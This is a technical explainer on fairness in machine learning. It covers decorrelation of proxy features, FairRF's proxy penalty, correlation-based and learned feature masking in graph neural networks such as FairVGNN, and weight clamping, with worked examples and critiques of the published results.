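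The strength of this method is also adjustable. The final column is $\alpha z^* + (1 - \alpha) z$, so $\alpha = 1$ removes all the correlation and $\alpha = 0$ removes none. Fairlearn's user guide *Preprocessing* demonstrates the method on hospital records. The correlations between being African American and three other columns, including time in hospital, fell to zero, while the correlations among the other columns remained. Like the repair of Feldman and colleagues, the method needs the protected attribute for every new case.

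*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (He, Burghardt and Lerman, 2019) uses the same idea and shows that it guarantees predictions uncorrelated with the protected attribute if the final model is a linear regression. It also shows that the weights on the other columns are the same as in a regression that includes the protected attribute. Including the attribute keeps the other columns from serving as proxies for it, and decorrelation then leaves the attribute's own contribution out of the predictions. There is no such guarantee for other types of model.

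On average, the transformed columns in the three datasets had a correlation of 0.993 to 0.994 with the originals. An average over many columns can be this high even if a few of them change a lot. If a column's correlation with the protected attribute is $\rho$, its correlation with its own transformed version is $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.993 with the transformed version corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.12, which is a weak proxy. For years of employment in the example, where $\rho$ is 0.45, the correlation with the transformed version is 0.89.

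### How a nonlinear model recovers the attribute

For two groups, zero correlation means only that the groups have equal averages. If half the men had two years of employment, half had ten, and every woman had six, the correlation between years of employment and gender would be zero. A model that can check whether a value is close to six would still identify every woman. Fairlearn's documentation warns that nonlinear relationships may remain, and recommends the tool mainly for linear models.

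The transformation can also introduce a new way to infer gender. In the table, every man's decorrelated value ends in .7 and every woman's in .3, because the original values were whole numbers and the method shifted the two groups by different amounts. A linear model can't use the decimals, since its score can only rise or fall steadily with the column. A more flexible model can use them to infer everyone's gender exactly, which it couldn't do before the transformation.

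Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) found something similar in practice in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*. They used TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables, which predicts the labels of new rows from labelled example rows without further training. On census data from Alabama, TabPFN predicted gender from the other columns with 77.2% accuracy before decorrelation and 100% after full decorrelation. Its accuracy in predicting the protected attribute also reached 100% on all seven of their other datasets after full decorrelation. Many columns in the census data are whole numbers or codes, so a clue like the decimals is a plausible explanation.

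Fairness worsened severely when the task was to predict incomes above $50,000. The parity gap rose from 14.2 points to 26.8 and the opportunity gap from 5.5 to 27.4. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 81.4%, as expected if the model had gained access to a useful column. The parity gap also widened on three other datasets, though the result for German credit is noisy. It barely changed on another three and narrowed slightly on the last. So a model that can recover the protected attribute does not always use it, probably because the attribute doesn't always help to predict the label.

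Kenfack and colleagues recommend transforming only the example rows and leaving new cases unchanged. On the income data, this reduced the accuracy of guessing gender to 53.8% and made the model fairer than with no intervention. It also works without knowing a new applicant's gender. However, the new cases still contain as much information about gender as before, although the model no longer learns how to use it from the example rows.

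The problem also occurs outside TabPFN. When Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*) trained XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on decorrelated data for the same income task, fairness became much worse. Decorrelation worked best with logistic regression. The two studies share several researchers and both propose rival methods, but their results agree with Fairlearn's own warning.

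### Penalising predictions that follow a proxy

A developer can leave a proxy column unchanged and limit how strongly the model responds to it. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) describes a method in which the user must choose how strongly to restrain each proxy by setting a separate "deweighting" parameter for it. For linear models, the method uses an idea from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

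FairRF, a method from Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, learns these settings during training. It is meant for cases where the protected attribute is missing altogether, even from the training data. The user lists some "related features" that they believe to be proxies. The model keeps them as inputs, but pays a penalty if its predictions correlate with them. Training minimises

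$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \eta \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lambda_j R_j + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lambda_j^2, \qquad R_j = \left| \sum_i (x_{ij} - \mu_j)(\hat{y}_i - \mu_{\hat{y}}) \right|$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. $R_j$ measures how closely the predictions $\hat{y}$ follow related feature $j$, and $\eta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The last term, with its setting $\beta$, discourages the method from putting all the weight on one feature.

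Zhao and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. If a feature has correlation $\rho$ with the protected attribute and the predictions are uncorrelated with the feature, then the correlation between the predictions and the attribute is at most $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. This guarantee is weak unless the proxy is nearly perfect. For the relationship column on Adult, they report a $\rho$ of 0.58, which gives a limit of 0.81. A limit of 0.1 would require a $\rho$ of about 0.995. The case for FairRF therefore depends on its experiments.

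On Adult, with gender protected, the related features were age, relationship and marital status. On the ProPublica data, with race protected, they were sex and two forms of the COMPAS risk rating. The table compares FairRF with deleting those features and with applying the same penalty to the protected attribute itself.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
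| Adult | unmodified model | 85.6% | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Adult | related features deleted | 80.1% | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Adult | FairRF | 83.2% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Adult | penalty on the attribute itself | 84.5% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| ProPublica | unmodified model | 68.1% | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| ProPublica | related features deleted | 59.5% | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| ProPublica | FairRF | 66.1% | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| ProPublica | penalty on the attribute itself | 67.4% | 12.2 | 15.4 |

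FairRF did better than deletion on every measure in both datasets. On Adult, it narrowed the parity gap by about 1 point for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.3 for deletion and 2.8 for the penalty on the attribute itself. On the ProPublica data, the ratio was 1.4 for FairRF and 7 for the penalty on the attribute, while deletion lost more than eight points of accuracy and slightly widened the parity gap. Working without the protected attribute therefore sacrifices more accuracy for the same reduction in the parity gap, even with well-chosen proxies.

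However, Zhao and colleagues define the two gaps using the groups' average predicted probabilities rather than the shares of people who receive a positive prediction. This is a problem because a model that pulls its scores towards the middle, say from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, halves such a gap without changing any decisions. FairRF's penalty encourages this, because $R_j$ shrinks when the predictions are less spread out.

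This might explain why, on Adult, the parity gap was smaller when Zhao and colleagues picked the related features at random (5.7 points) than when they used the features they had chosen. Accuracy was almost the same at 83.0%, but the opportunity gap was larger, at 4.1 points. On the ProPublica data, random features did clearly worse on all three measures, so the choice of proxies mattered there.

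### Cheap and expensive proxies

FairRF alternates between two steps. It trains the model with the weights $\lambda$ fixed, and then updates the weights with the model fixed. The update is

$$\lambda_j = \max\left\{0, \frac{c - R_j}{2\beta}\right\}$$

with the constant $c$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are three related features with $R$ equal to 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then $c$ is 0.7 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The feature that the predictions follow least gets the largest weight, and the feature that they follow most gets none.

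Zhao and colleagues examined the learned weights in a separate test, with a different selection of related features:

| Data | Feature | Correlation with label | Correlation with protected attribute | Learned weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Age | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Adult | Workclass | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Adult | Education | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Adult | Relation | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
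| ProPublica | Duration | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| ProPublica | Sex | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| ProPublica | Decile | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| ProPublica | Score | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

They conclude that FairRF favours features that correlate strongly with the protected attribute and weakly with the label. Duration fits that description, but the update never uses the protected attribute, so it can't favour features for their correlation with it. Duration has a large weight because it barely predicts the label. A model trained to predict the label gains little from using it, so $R$ is small. In both datasets, the weights fall steadily as the correlation with the label rises, whatever the correlation with the attribute. Age's correlation with the protected attribute is only 0.05, yet it has almost the same weight as Duration.

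Even so, the weights show where fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy. In a linear model, the square of a column's correlation with the label is the share of the label's variation that the column accounts for on its own. Duration is a moderately strong proxy for race but accounts for only 0.04% of that variation, so a model loses almost no accuracy if its predictions are prevented from following Duration. Relation accounts for 17%, so the same restriction on Relation reduces accuracy considerably.

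However, when reducing a proxy's influence loses little accuracy, it often does little for fairness either. If the predictions barely correlate with a column, that column probably contributes little to the gap, except perhaps in combination with others. The columns that contribute most tend to predict both the label and the protected attribute, as Relation does, and FairRF gave Relation a weight of zero. Learned weights are therefore likely to preserve accuracy but achieve less parity.

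On Adult, equal, fixed weights on the related features gave 82.2% accuracy and a parity gap of 5.7 points, compared with 83.2% and 6.6 points for learned weights. The opportunity gap was larger with fixed weights, at 6.5 points compared with 2.5. On the ProPublica data, learned weights were better on all three measures, with accuracy three points higher. Raising $\eta$ on Adult made the predictions fairer, but accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain strength. A developer can probably narrow a gap slightly without losing much accuracy, but closing a large one usually means also restraining the proxies whose restraint reduces accuracy more.

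How much of that drop in accuracy is a real loss depends on the labels. Feldman and colleagues point out that if a model owes some of its accuracy to reproducing past discrimination, losing that accuracy may be the desired result. Reducing a proxy's influence could lower accuracy substantially when measured against biased labels but only slightly when measured against fair ones.

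## Masking features in graph data, first by rule and then by learning

In a table, each column has a single correlation with the protected attribute, and a developer can mask the column if that correlation is too high. This is harder in a graph because propagation changes the features before the network uses them. A feature that carries no information about group membership in the raw data can become a proxy for it once the network averages the feature over neighbours, and a developer who checks only the raw data will not mask it.

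### How propagation turns a harmless feature into a proxy

Suppose people A and B belong to group 0, and C and D to group 1. A feature has the value 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D, so its correlation with the group is zero. B is linked to A and C, and D has no links. One round of propagation replaces each person's value with the average of their own value and their neighbours' values.

| Person | Group | Neighbours | Value before | Value after |
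|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | A and C | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | B | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

The average is now 0.58 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1, and the correlation is −0.67. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to everyone with a value of at least 0.5. Before propagation, it selects one person from each group. After propagation, it selects both members of group 0 and one member of group 1, so the parity gap rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

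The new information comes from the edges. B and D start with the same value, but B's neighbours both have a 1 and D has no neighbours. Propagation can also weaken a proxy. With the same edges, a feature that is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D has a correlation of −1 before propagation and −0.81 after. In the first example, a second round of averaging weakens the correlation from −0.67 to −0.56.

Wang and colleagues built a masking method, *FairVGNN* (Fair View Graph Neural Network), to address this problem. They first measured how propagation changes features' correlations with the protected attribute. On the German credit graph, one feature that was almost unrelated to gender became highly correlated with it. On the Credit graph, where the protected attribute is age, the correlations changed much less.

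Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to *homophily*, the tendency of people in the same group to be neighbours. They measure it at 0.80 on German and 0.96 on Credit, and argue that higher homophily means less change. Homophily can't be the whole explanation, because it was perfect in the earlier example when each of the ten loan applicants was linked to everyone of the same gender and nobody else, yet one round of averaging raised the correlation between years of employment and gender from 0.45 to 1. If neighbours have the same value of a feature, averaging doesn't change it, so its correlations stay the same. The Credit graph links people with similar spending and payments, so this may better explain the difference.

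High homophily in the protected attribute usually makes leakage worse, as *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also argues. But leakage doesn't require homophily: it occurs in the four-person example, where one of the two edges joins the groups.

Kose and Shen (2022), in *Fair Node Representation Learning via Adaptive Data Augmentation*, derive a limit on the total correlation between the protected attribute and the averaged features:

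$$\sum_i |\rho_i| \le \|c\|_1 \left( \|\delta\|_1 \max(\gamma_1, \gamma_2) + 2N\Delta \right)$$

Here $\delta$ contains the difference between the two groups' averages for each feature, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ depend on how many people have neighbours in the other group and what share of those people's neighbours that group makes up. $N$ is the number of people, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between anyone's value and their group's average, and $c$ adjusts for how spread out the averaged features are.

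The formula depends on the features, the choice of people and the edges, all of which a developer could change. It is a very weak guarantee, however. In the four-person example, the groups start with equal averages, so $\delta$ is zero and only the last term remains. With $c = 2$, $N = 4$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the limit is 8, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The last term grows with the number of people, so the limit is usually even less informative on a real graph.

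### Masking correlated features more often

In *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning*, Köse and Shen (2021) mask features at random, with a higher probability for those that correlate with the protected attribute. They added this rule to GRACE, a *contrastive learning* method that trains an encoder without labels. GRACE makes two altered copies of the graph and trains the encoder to give each person representations that are similar across the copies and different from everyone else's. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from these representations.

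Ordinary contrastive learning masks all features with the same probability. Köse and Shen instead keep feature $i$ with probability

$$P(m_i = 1) = p_i \,(1 - b)$$

where $b$ is a base masking rate and $p_i$ is the p-value of the feature's correlation with the protected attribute. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two were unrelated. A strong correlation has a p-value near zero, so the feature is almost always masked.

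They prove that the rule leaves less total correlation, on average, than masking every feature at the same rate. With two features whose correlations are 0.1 and 0.5, keep probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 leave an expected total of 0.18, while keeping each with probability 0.5 leaves 0.30. The same would be true of any rule whose keep probabilities fall as the correlation rises. The proof covers only the raw features, not correlations that appear during propagation.

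A drawback of using p-values is that they depend on the number of people as well as the strength of the correlation. With 100 people and a base rate of 0.4, the rule keeps a feature with a correlation of 0.05 about 37% of the time. With the 6,185 people in one of Köse and Shen's graphs, it keeps the same feature less than 0.01% of the time, and it keeps a feature with a correlation of only 0.03 1% of the time. On a large graph, the rule therefore removes very weak proxies almost as reliably as strong ones, along with any useful information they contain.

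Köse and Shen tested the method on smaller versions of the two Pokec social networks, containing only people whose region and field of work were known. Region was the protected attribute. They averaged the results over three random splits of the data.

| Graph | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GRACE | 65.99% | 5.43 | 4.83 |
| Pokec-z | masking by p-value | 63.63% | 3.43 | 3.75 |
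| Pokec-n | GRACE | 66.16% | 6.45 | 8.16 |
| Pokec-n | masking by p-value | 64.34% | 2.34 | 3.87 |

For each point of accuracy lost, the parity gap fell by 0.8 points on Pokec-z and by 2.3 points on Pokec-n. The improvement on Pokec-z is uncertain because the parity gap under GRACE had a standard deviation of 2 points across the splits, which is as large as the improvement.

They also tried deleting edges, mainly those between people from the same region, which make up 96% of the edges in both graphs. Their simplest rule would have to delete about 97% of the same-region edges on Pokec-z to leave about as many edges within regions as between them, so they capped the deletion rate at 85%. This lowered the parity gap on Pokec-z to 2.81 points and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points. On Pokec-n, accuracy was unchanged, but the gap narrowed only to 5.72 points. Masking was much more effective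 than this kind of edge deletion on Pokec-n, but not on Pokec-z.

Combining masking with edge deletion restored most or all of the accuracy lost by masking alone. On Pokec-z, one combination reached 66.09% accuracy and a parity gap of 2.93 points with the same masking rates. Masking alone therefore lost accuracy partly because of how contrastive training works, not only because the masked features were useful.

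*FairProp* points out that edges contain information about both the task and the protected attribute, so deleting edges to remove information about the attribute also disturbs information about the task. The effect on a feature can also be hard to predict. In the four-person example, deleting the link between A and B, who are in the same group, strengthens the correlation slightly, from −0.67 to −0.71, while deleting the link between B and C, who are in different groups, returns it to zero. *FairProp* modifies the propagation step instead of the edges.

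In their 2022 work, Kose and Shen replaced the p-value with the size of the difference between the groups' averages. The probability of masking feature $i$ became

$$p_i^{(m)} = \min\left(\frac{\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_i}{\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\bar{\delta}_j},\; 1\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of features, $\alpha$ sets how much to mask overall, and $\bar{\delta}_i$ is the difference for feature $i$, rescaled so that the smallest difference is 0 and the largest is 1. If three features have differences of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the masking probabilities are 0, 0.15 and 0.75. A weak proxy now usually survives, however many people are in the graph. But the rule still measures the difference before propagation. In the four-person example, the feature has the same average in both groups, so the rule would never mask it if any other feature differed between them.

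### Ranking features before or after propagation

The obvious correction is to measure correlations after propagating the features. Wang and colleagues compared this with the usual order. They ranked the features by the absolute value of their correlation with the protected attribute, once in the raw data and once after propagation, and masked the top four in each ranking, including the protected attribute itself.

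The table shows results for GCN and a plain network that ignores the edges. The last column shows how much the parity gap shrinks for each point of AUC lost, compared with masking nothing.

| Graph | Model | Top four masked | AUC | Parity gap | Reduction per AUC point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | none | 74.11% | 35.17 | |
| German | GCN | ranked before propagation | 73.78% | 11.39 | 72 |
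| German | GCN | ranked after propagation | 72.75% | 8.29 | 20 |
| German | plain network | none | 71.98% | 29.26 | |
| German | plain network | ranked before propagation | 69.89% | 8.25 | 10 |
| German | plain network | ranked after propagation | 70.54% | 6.58 | 16 |
| Credit | GCN | none | 73.86% | 12.86 | |
| Credit | GCN | either ranking | 72.92% | 12.00 | 0.9 |
| Credit | plain network | none | 74.46% | 11.85 | |
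| Credit | plain network | either ranking | 73.49% | 11.50 | 0.4 |

On German, masking four of the 27 features removed most of the parity gap and reduced AUC only slightly. Ranking the features after propagation narrowed the GCN's gap by a further 3.1 points but lowered AUC by another point, a far larger loss per point of gap removed than for the first 24 points.

The ratio of 72 is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a loss of 0.33 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the unmasked GCN's AUC across runs (0.37). If the true loss were 0.7 points, the ratio would be 34. Measuring utility by F1 instead of AUC also reverses the order of the two ratios, giving 29 for ranking before propagation and 35 for ranking after.

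Some of the improvement must also come from masking gender, which was an input to the unmasked model. The table has no row with only gender masked, so we can't tell how much of the 24 points came from masking the three proxies. In the single-feature test, masking gender alone still left a gap.

They take the smaller gaps under the second ranking as evidence that a masking method should consider propagation. However, the plain network also has a smaller gap and a higher AUC under that ranking, and correlations after propagation should be irrelevant to it because it does no propagation. At least part of the advantage therefore has another cause, such as random variation or a lucky choice of proxies. The GCN's gap narrowed more than the plain network's, by 3.1 points compared with 1.7, but this difference is small for a graph of 1,000 people. With GIN, another type of GNN, ranking after propagation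 narrowed the parity gap from 3.0 points to 1.5 but widened the opportunity gap from 1.7 to 2.7.

The four-person example shows that propagation can create a proxy. It is still uncertain how much fairness a developer gains in practice by checking for such proxies, and this experiment is only weak evidence that the gain is large.

On Credit, both rankings gave the same results for the GCN, as expected if the correlations hardly change. More importantly, masking barely narrowed the gap, even though four of 13 features is a larger share here. Propagation doesn't explain this, since masking also barely helped the plain network. The nine remaining features together probably still contain enough information to separate younger from older card holders in ways that affect the prediction. Masking more features might narrow the gap, but masking the first four already reduced AUC by about a point.

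### FairVGNN's learned mask

A fixed rule requires the developer to decide how many features to mask and how to rank them. The best ranking may differ between types of GNN, because each combines neighbours' features in its own way. FairVGNN learns the mask during training instead. It has four parts:

- The *generator* holds the keep probabilities and produces masks.
- The *encoder* is a GNN that turns the masked features and the edges into a representation of each person.
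- The *classifier* predicts the label from the representation.
- The *discriminator* predicts the protected attribute from the same representation.

FairVGNN's discriminator works on representations that already include neighbours' features, so it can detect when propagation turns a harmless feature into a proxy for the protected attribute. The generator can then learn to mask that feature without anyone calculating a correlation. FairVGNN leaves the edges unchanged.

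The generator stores two scores for each feature, $\pi_{i1}$ for keeping it and $\pi_{i2}$ for masking it, which makes only 54 numbers for German. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the generator should keep the feature in 80% of masks. But a random choice between 0 and 1 makes the scores hard to train. Training adjusts each number based on how a tiny change in it would alter the error, and a tiny change in a score usually leaves the choice, and therefore the error, unchanged.

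FairVGNN avoids this with the *Gumbel-Softmax* method, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation:

$$p_{i1} = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_{i1} + g_{i1})/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((\log \pi_{i1} + g_{i1})/\tau\big) + \exp\big((\log \pi_{i2} + g_{i2})/\tau\big)}$$

The random numbers $g_{i1}$ and $g_{i2}$ come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the "keep" side larger in exactly 80% of draws when the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ pushes the result closer to 0 or 1. If the two random numbers are 0.2 and 1.0, $p_{i1}$ is 0.64 at a temperature of 1 and 0.997 at a temperature of 0.1. If they are −0.5 and 1.5, $p_{i1}$ is 0.35 at a temperature of 1 and 0.002 at 0.1, so that draw masks the feature.

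The network can multiply the feature by this number directly, or it can use a hard 0 or 1 to make the prediction and use the smooth number only to calculate how to adjust the scores.

In each round of training, the generator draws ten masks, which produce ten versions, or *views*, of the features. Wang and colleagues say that this variety also helps the model generalise, much as adding noise to training data does. The parts then have different goals. The discriminator learns to assign a high probability $d$ to people in group 1 and a low probability to people in group 0. The generator adjusts its scores to minimise

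$$\mathcal{L}_g = \mathbb{E}\big[(d - 0.5)^2\big] + \alpha \,\lVert \mathbf{m} - \mathbf{1} \rVert^2$$

The first term is smallest when the discriminator gives everyone a probability of 0.5, while a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.16. The second term penalises masking so that the generator doesn't remove useful features unnecessarily. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals $\alpha$ times the number of masked features.

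Training alternates between these goals. In a typical round, FairVGNN:

1. draws the ten masks and applies them to the features;
2. trains the discriminator to recognise the protected attribute from the representations;
3. trains the encoder and classifier to predict the label;
4. trains the generator to bring the discriminator's outputs closer to 0.5;
5. clamps the encoder's first-layer weights, with tighter limits for features that the generator often masks.

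The discriminator also guides the encoder towards representations with less information about the protected attribute, so fairness doesn't depend on the mask alone. Each part trains for 5 or 10 steps per round, for 200 to 400 rounds. Wang and colleagues chose these settings, along with the learning rates and $\alpha$, by trying several values on each dataset.

The values tested for $\alpha$ were 0, 0.5 and 1, which are strange choices given the formula. The first term cannot exceed 0.25, because $d$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, fully masking one feature adds 0.5 to the loss, twice the most that masking could subtract. The loss is therefore lowest when no feature is fully masked and at most some are slightly weakened. As the formula is written, only $\alpha = 0$ of the three values gives much incentive to mask features. An implementation that averaged the penalty over the 27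 features on German, instead of summing it, would reduce the penalty for one masked feature to about 0.02 and avoid this problem.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that the generator and discriminator can in principle eliminate the parity gap. Their Theorem 1 assumes no penalty on masking ($\alpha = 0$), an optimal discriminator, and a prediction that depends on the protected attribute only through the representation $h$.

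First, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$d^*(h) = \frac{P(h \mid s=1)}{P(h \mid s=1) + P(h \mid s=0)}$$

which is the probability that someone with representation $h$ belongs to group 1. Second, the generator's loss reaches its minimum when this equals 0.5 for every $h$, which means that each representation is equally common in both groups. Third, the classifier uses only the representation, so the two groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

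$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) = \int P(\hat{y}=1 \mid h)\,P(h \mid s=1)\,dh = \int P(\hat{y}=1 \mid h)\,P(h \mid s=0)\,dh = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)$$

The formula for $d^*$ is correct only if the groups are the same size. If 70% of people are men, a discriminator with no useful information should output 0.7 for everyone, not 0.5. The generator's loss is still lowest when the representations contain no information about gender, because the best discriminator's outputs must average 0.7, and among all outputs with that average, a constant 0.7 gives the smallest squared distance from 0.5.

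A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows the parity gap can be zero, but not how much utility a model would have at that point. Masking every feature gives everyone the same representation, which satisfies the theorem but leaves a constant classifier. The generator's loss doesn't reward predicting the label, so with $\alpha = 0$ nothing in it discourages this solution. A positive $\alpha$ discourages it, but then the theorem no longer applies.

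The assumption of a perfect discriminator also fails in the experiments, where the discriminator is a single linear layer. In the earlier example, half the men have two years of employment, half have ten, and every woman has six. If the representation contains only years of employment and the groups are equally large, the best linear discriminator outputs 0.5 for everyone, and the generator's loss is zero. Yet a classifier with a cutoff at five years approves all the women and half the men, a parity gap of 50 points. A more flexible discriminator would separate the groups, but it may be harder to train.

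### Instability, and removing parts of the method

Even a suitable discriminator has to adapt to an encoder and a generator that change throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the masked features may still reveal the protected attribute in practice. They attribute this to the instability of adversarial training, in which networks are trained on opposing objectives, and to the classifier learning at the same time. In the method's code repository, *FairVGNN* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), they also warn that results vary between runs because one of the propagation operations is not deterministic.

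Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* that training is still unstable with methods of this kind. They attribute this to the randomness of the masks and the conflict between fairness and utility. To make training more stable, they limit how sharply the model's output can change and drop some people from training when pursuing fairness makes the model overfit to them.

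Other successors keep the learned mask but replace the discriminator with a direct measure of how much the groups differ. *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) applies the mask after the encoder. It separates the representation into components, aiming to confine information about the protected attribute to one of them, and then learns a mask that weakens that component. Its loss is the covariance between the protected attribute and each masked part of the representation. This loss is easier to minimise than one that depends on a discriminator trained at the same time, but the covariance in the employment example above is zero, so that representation would pass this test as well.

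FairGLite, introduced in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), compares the whole distribution of representations across groups. It measures whether two people from the same group tend to have more similar representations than two people from different groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical, which is what Theorem 1 requires. FairGLite is also designed for graphs where few people disclose the protected attribute. It predicts the attribute for everyone else and applies the fairness loss mainly where the prediction is confident. Errors in these predictions carry over into the mask.

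To test whether adversarial training contributes to FairVGNN's fairness, Wang and colleagues switched off weight clamping and then removed either the discriminator or the generator by giving it no training steps. Removing either one made predictions less fair, on average over five runs. Removing the discriminator usually reduced fairness more.

This ordering makes sense because an untrained discriminator makes arbitrary guesses, so a generator that tries to bring them to 0.5 learns nothing about the protected attribute. Without a trained generator, the masks stay as random as they started, but the discriminator can still guide the encoder's training. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for the better results without the generator. It implies that some of FairVGNN's fairness comes from adversarial training of the encoder, which does not need a learned mask.

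The test supports the claim that the learned mask adds something, but it includes only the reduced models' fairness gaps, not their utility. A model can narrow its gaps by masking more and predicting worse, so the comparison would be more convincing at equal AUC. The test also lacks a version that combines the trained discriminator with a fixed mask over the top four features. That version would show whether learning which features to mask works better than choosing them by correlation.

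## Clamping the encoder's weights, and what the combined method achieved

A learned mask rarely removes a proxy completely, and the encoder can partly offset the masking by giving the proxy a larger weight, so FairVGNN also clamps the encoder's first-layer weights.

### The clamping rule

The encoder's first layer turns each person's features into 16 weighted sums. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of feature $j$ in sum $i$, and let $p_j$ be the keep probability of the feature. After each round of adversarial training, FairVGNN replaces the weight with

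$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(W_{ij})\,\min\big(|W_{ij}|,\; \epsilon\, p_j\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The table shows how the rule affects three invented weights when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

| Feature | Keep probability | Weight before | Limit | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

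The first feature's weight was twice the third's before clamping and is a nineteenth of the third's afterwards. The mask also lets the first feature through only a nineteenth as often as the third, so for equal feature values its average contribution to the sum is 1/361 of the third's.

FairVGNN estimates the keep probabilities from the ten masks it draws in each round. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, a feature with a true keep probability of 0.2 is missing from all ten about 11% of the time. Its limit is then zero, so the clamp sets all its first-layer weights to zero. Training can rebuild them in later rounds, but these resets make the method more random.

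Wang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for $\epsilon$. The starting weights of a layer with 27 inputs and 16 outputs are commonly drawn at random between −0.37 and 0.37. On the German graph, $\epsilon = 1$ would therefore at first affect only features with a keep probability below about 0.4, while $\epsilon = 0.01$ would shrink nearly every weight.

### Earlier limits on weights

Weight clamping became well known through image generation. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) trained an image-generating network against a second network, the critic, that scores real and generated images. The difference between the average scores measures how far the generated images are from real ones, but only if the critic's score can't change too quickly as an image changes. To enforce this requirement, called a *Lipschitz constraint*, they clamped all the critic's weights to between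 −0.01 and 0.01 after every update.

Arjovsky and colleagues called clamping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint, but kept it because it was simple and worked well enough. A high limit can slow the critic's training because the weights may take a long time to reach it. In a network with many layers, a low limit can shrink the signal used to adjust the weights to almost nothing. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that clamping also pushed the critic towards very simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), a review, describes the method as needing little computation but likely to reduce what a network can learn if the limit is too low.

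Fading training signals are a smaller risk for FairVGNN because it clamps only the first layer of a shallow encoder. Oversimplification may be a bigger risk, since the 16 sums can differ only in the signs of their weights if $\epsilon$ is so low that every weight reaches its limit.

NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues that trains a GNN to ignore flips of the protected attribute, restricts weights by *spectral normalisation*. It divides a layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any input vector:

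$$\tilde{W} = \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert_2}$$

After normalisation, a layer's weighted sums can't change by more than its input does. Agarwal and colleagues use this to limit how much a person's representation changes when only the protected attribute flips from 0 to 1. The limit is the product of the layers' stretching factors, which normalisation sets to 1. Their derivation ignores changes in the neighbours' representations, and the method normalises only the weights that apply to a person's own features.

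The limit also concerns a different kind of fairness. If the protected attribute is not among the inputs, flipping it changes nothing, but the model can still use proxies freely. Normalisation does not single out proxies either, because it divides every weight in the matrix by the same number. It would divide the three weights in the table by 0.448, giving 0.89, −0.07 and 0.45. All three would grow in magnitude, and the first would still be twice the third.

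Agarwal and colleagues tested normalisation separately from the rest of NIFTY on the Bail graph:

| Model (GCN on Bail) | AUC | F1 | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.5% | 77.5% | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Normalisation only | 80.0% | 67.5% | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Training on altered copies only | 84.8% | 76.2% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Both | 81.4% | 69.2% | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Normalisation alone narrowed the parity gap by only 0.4 points for each point of AUC lost, compared with 2.5 for training on altered copies. It did better at its intended purpose: the share of people whose prediction changed when the attribute was flipped fell from 9.0% to 2.6%. The loss of 6.5 AUC points may not be typical. Wang and colleagues later replaced the clamp in FairVGNN with spectral normalisation, and FairVGNN's AUC on the same graph was 86.1%.

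Chen and colleagues also use a Lipschitz constraint to stabilise adversarial masking, and enforce it by adjusting one block of weights at a time.

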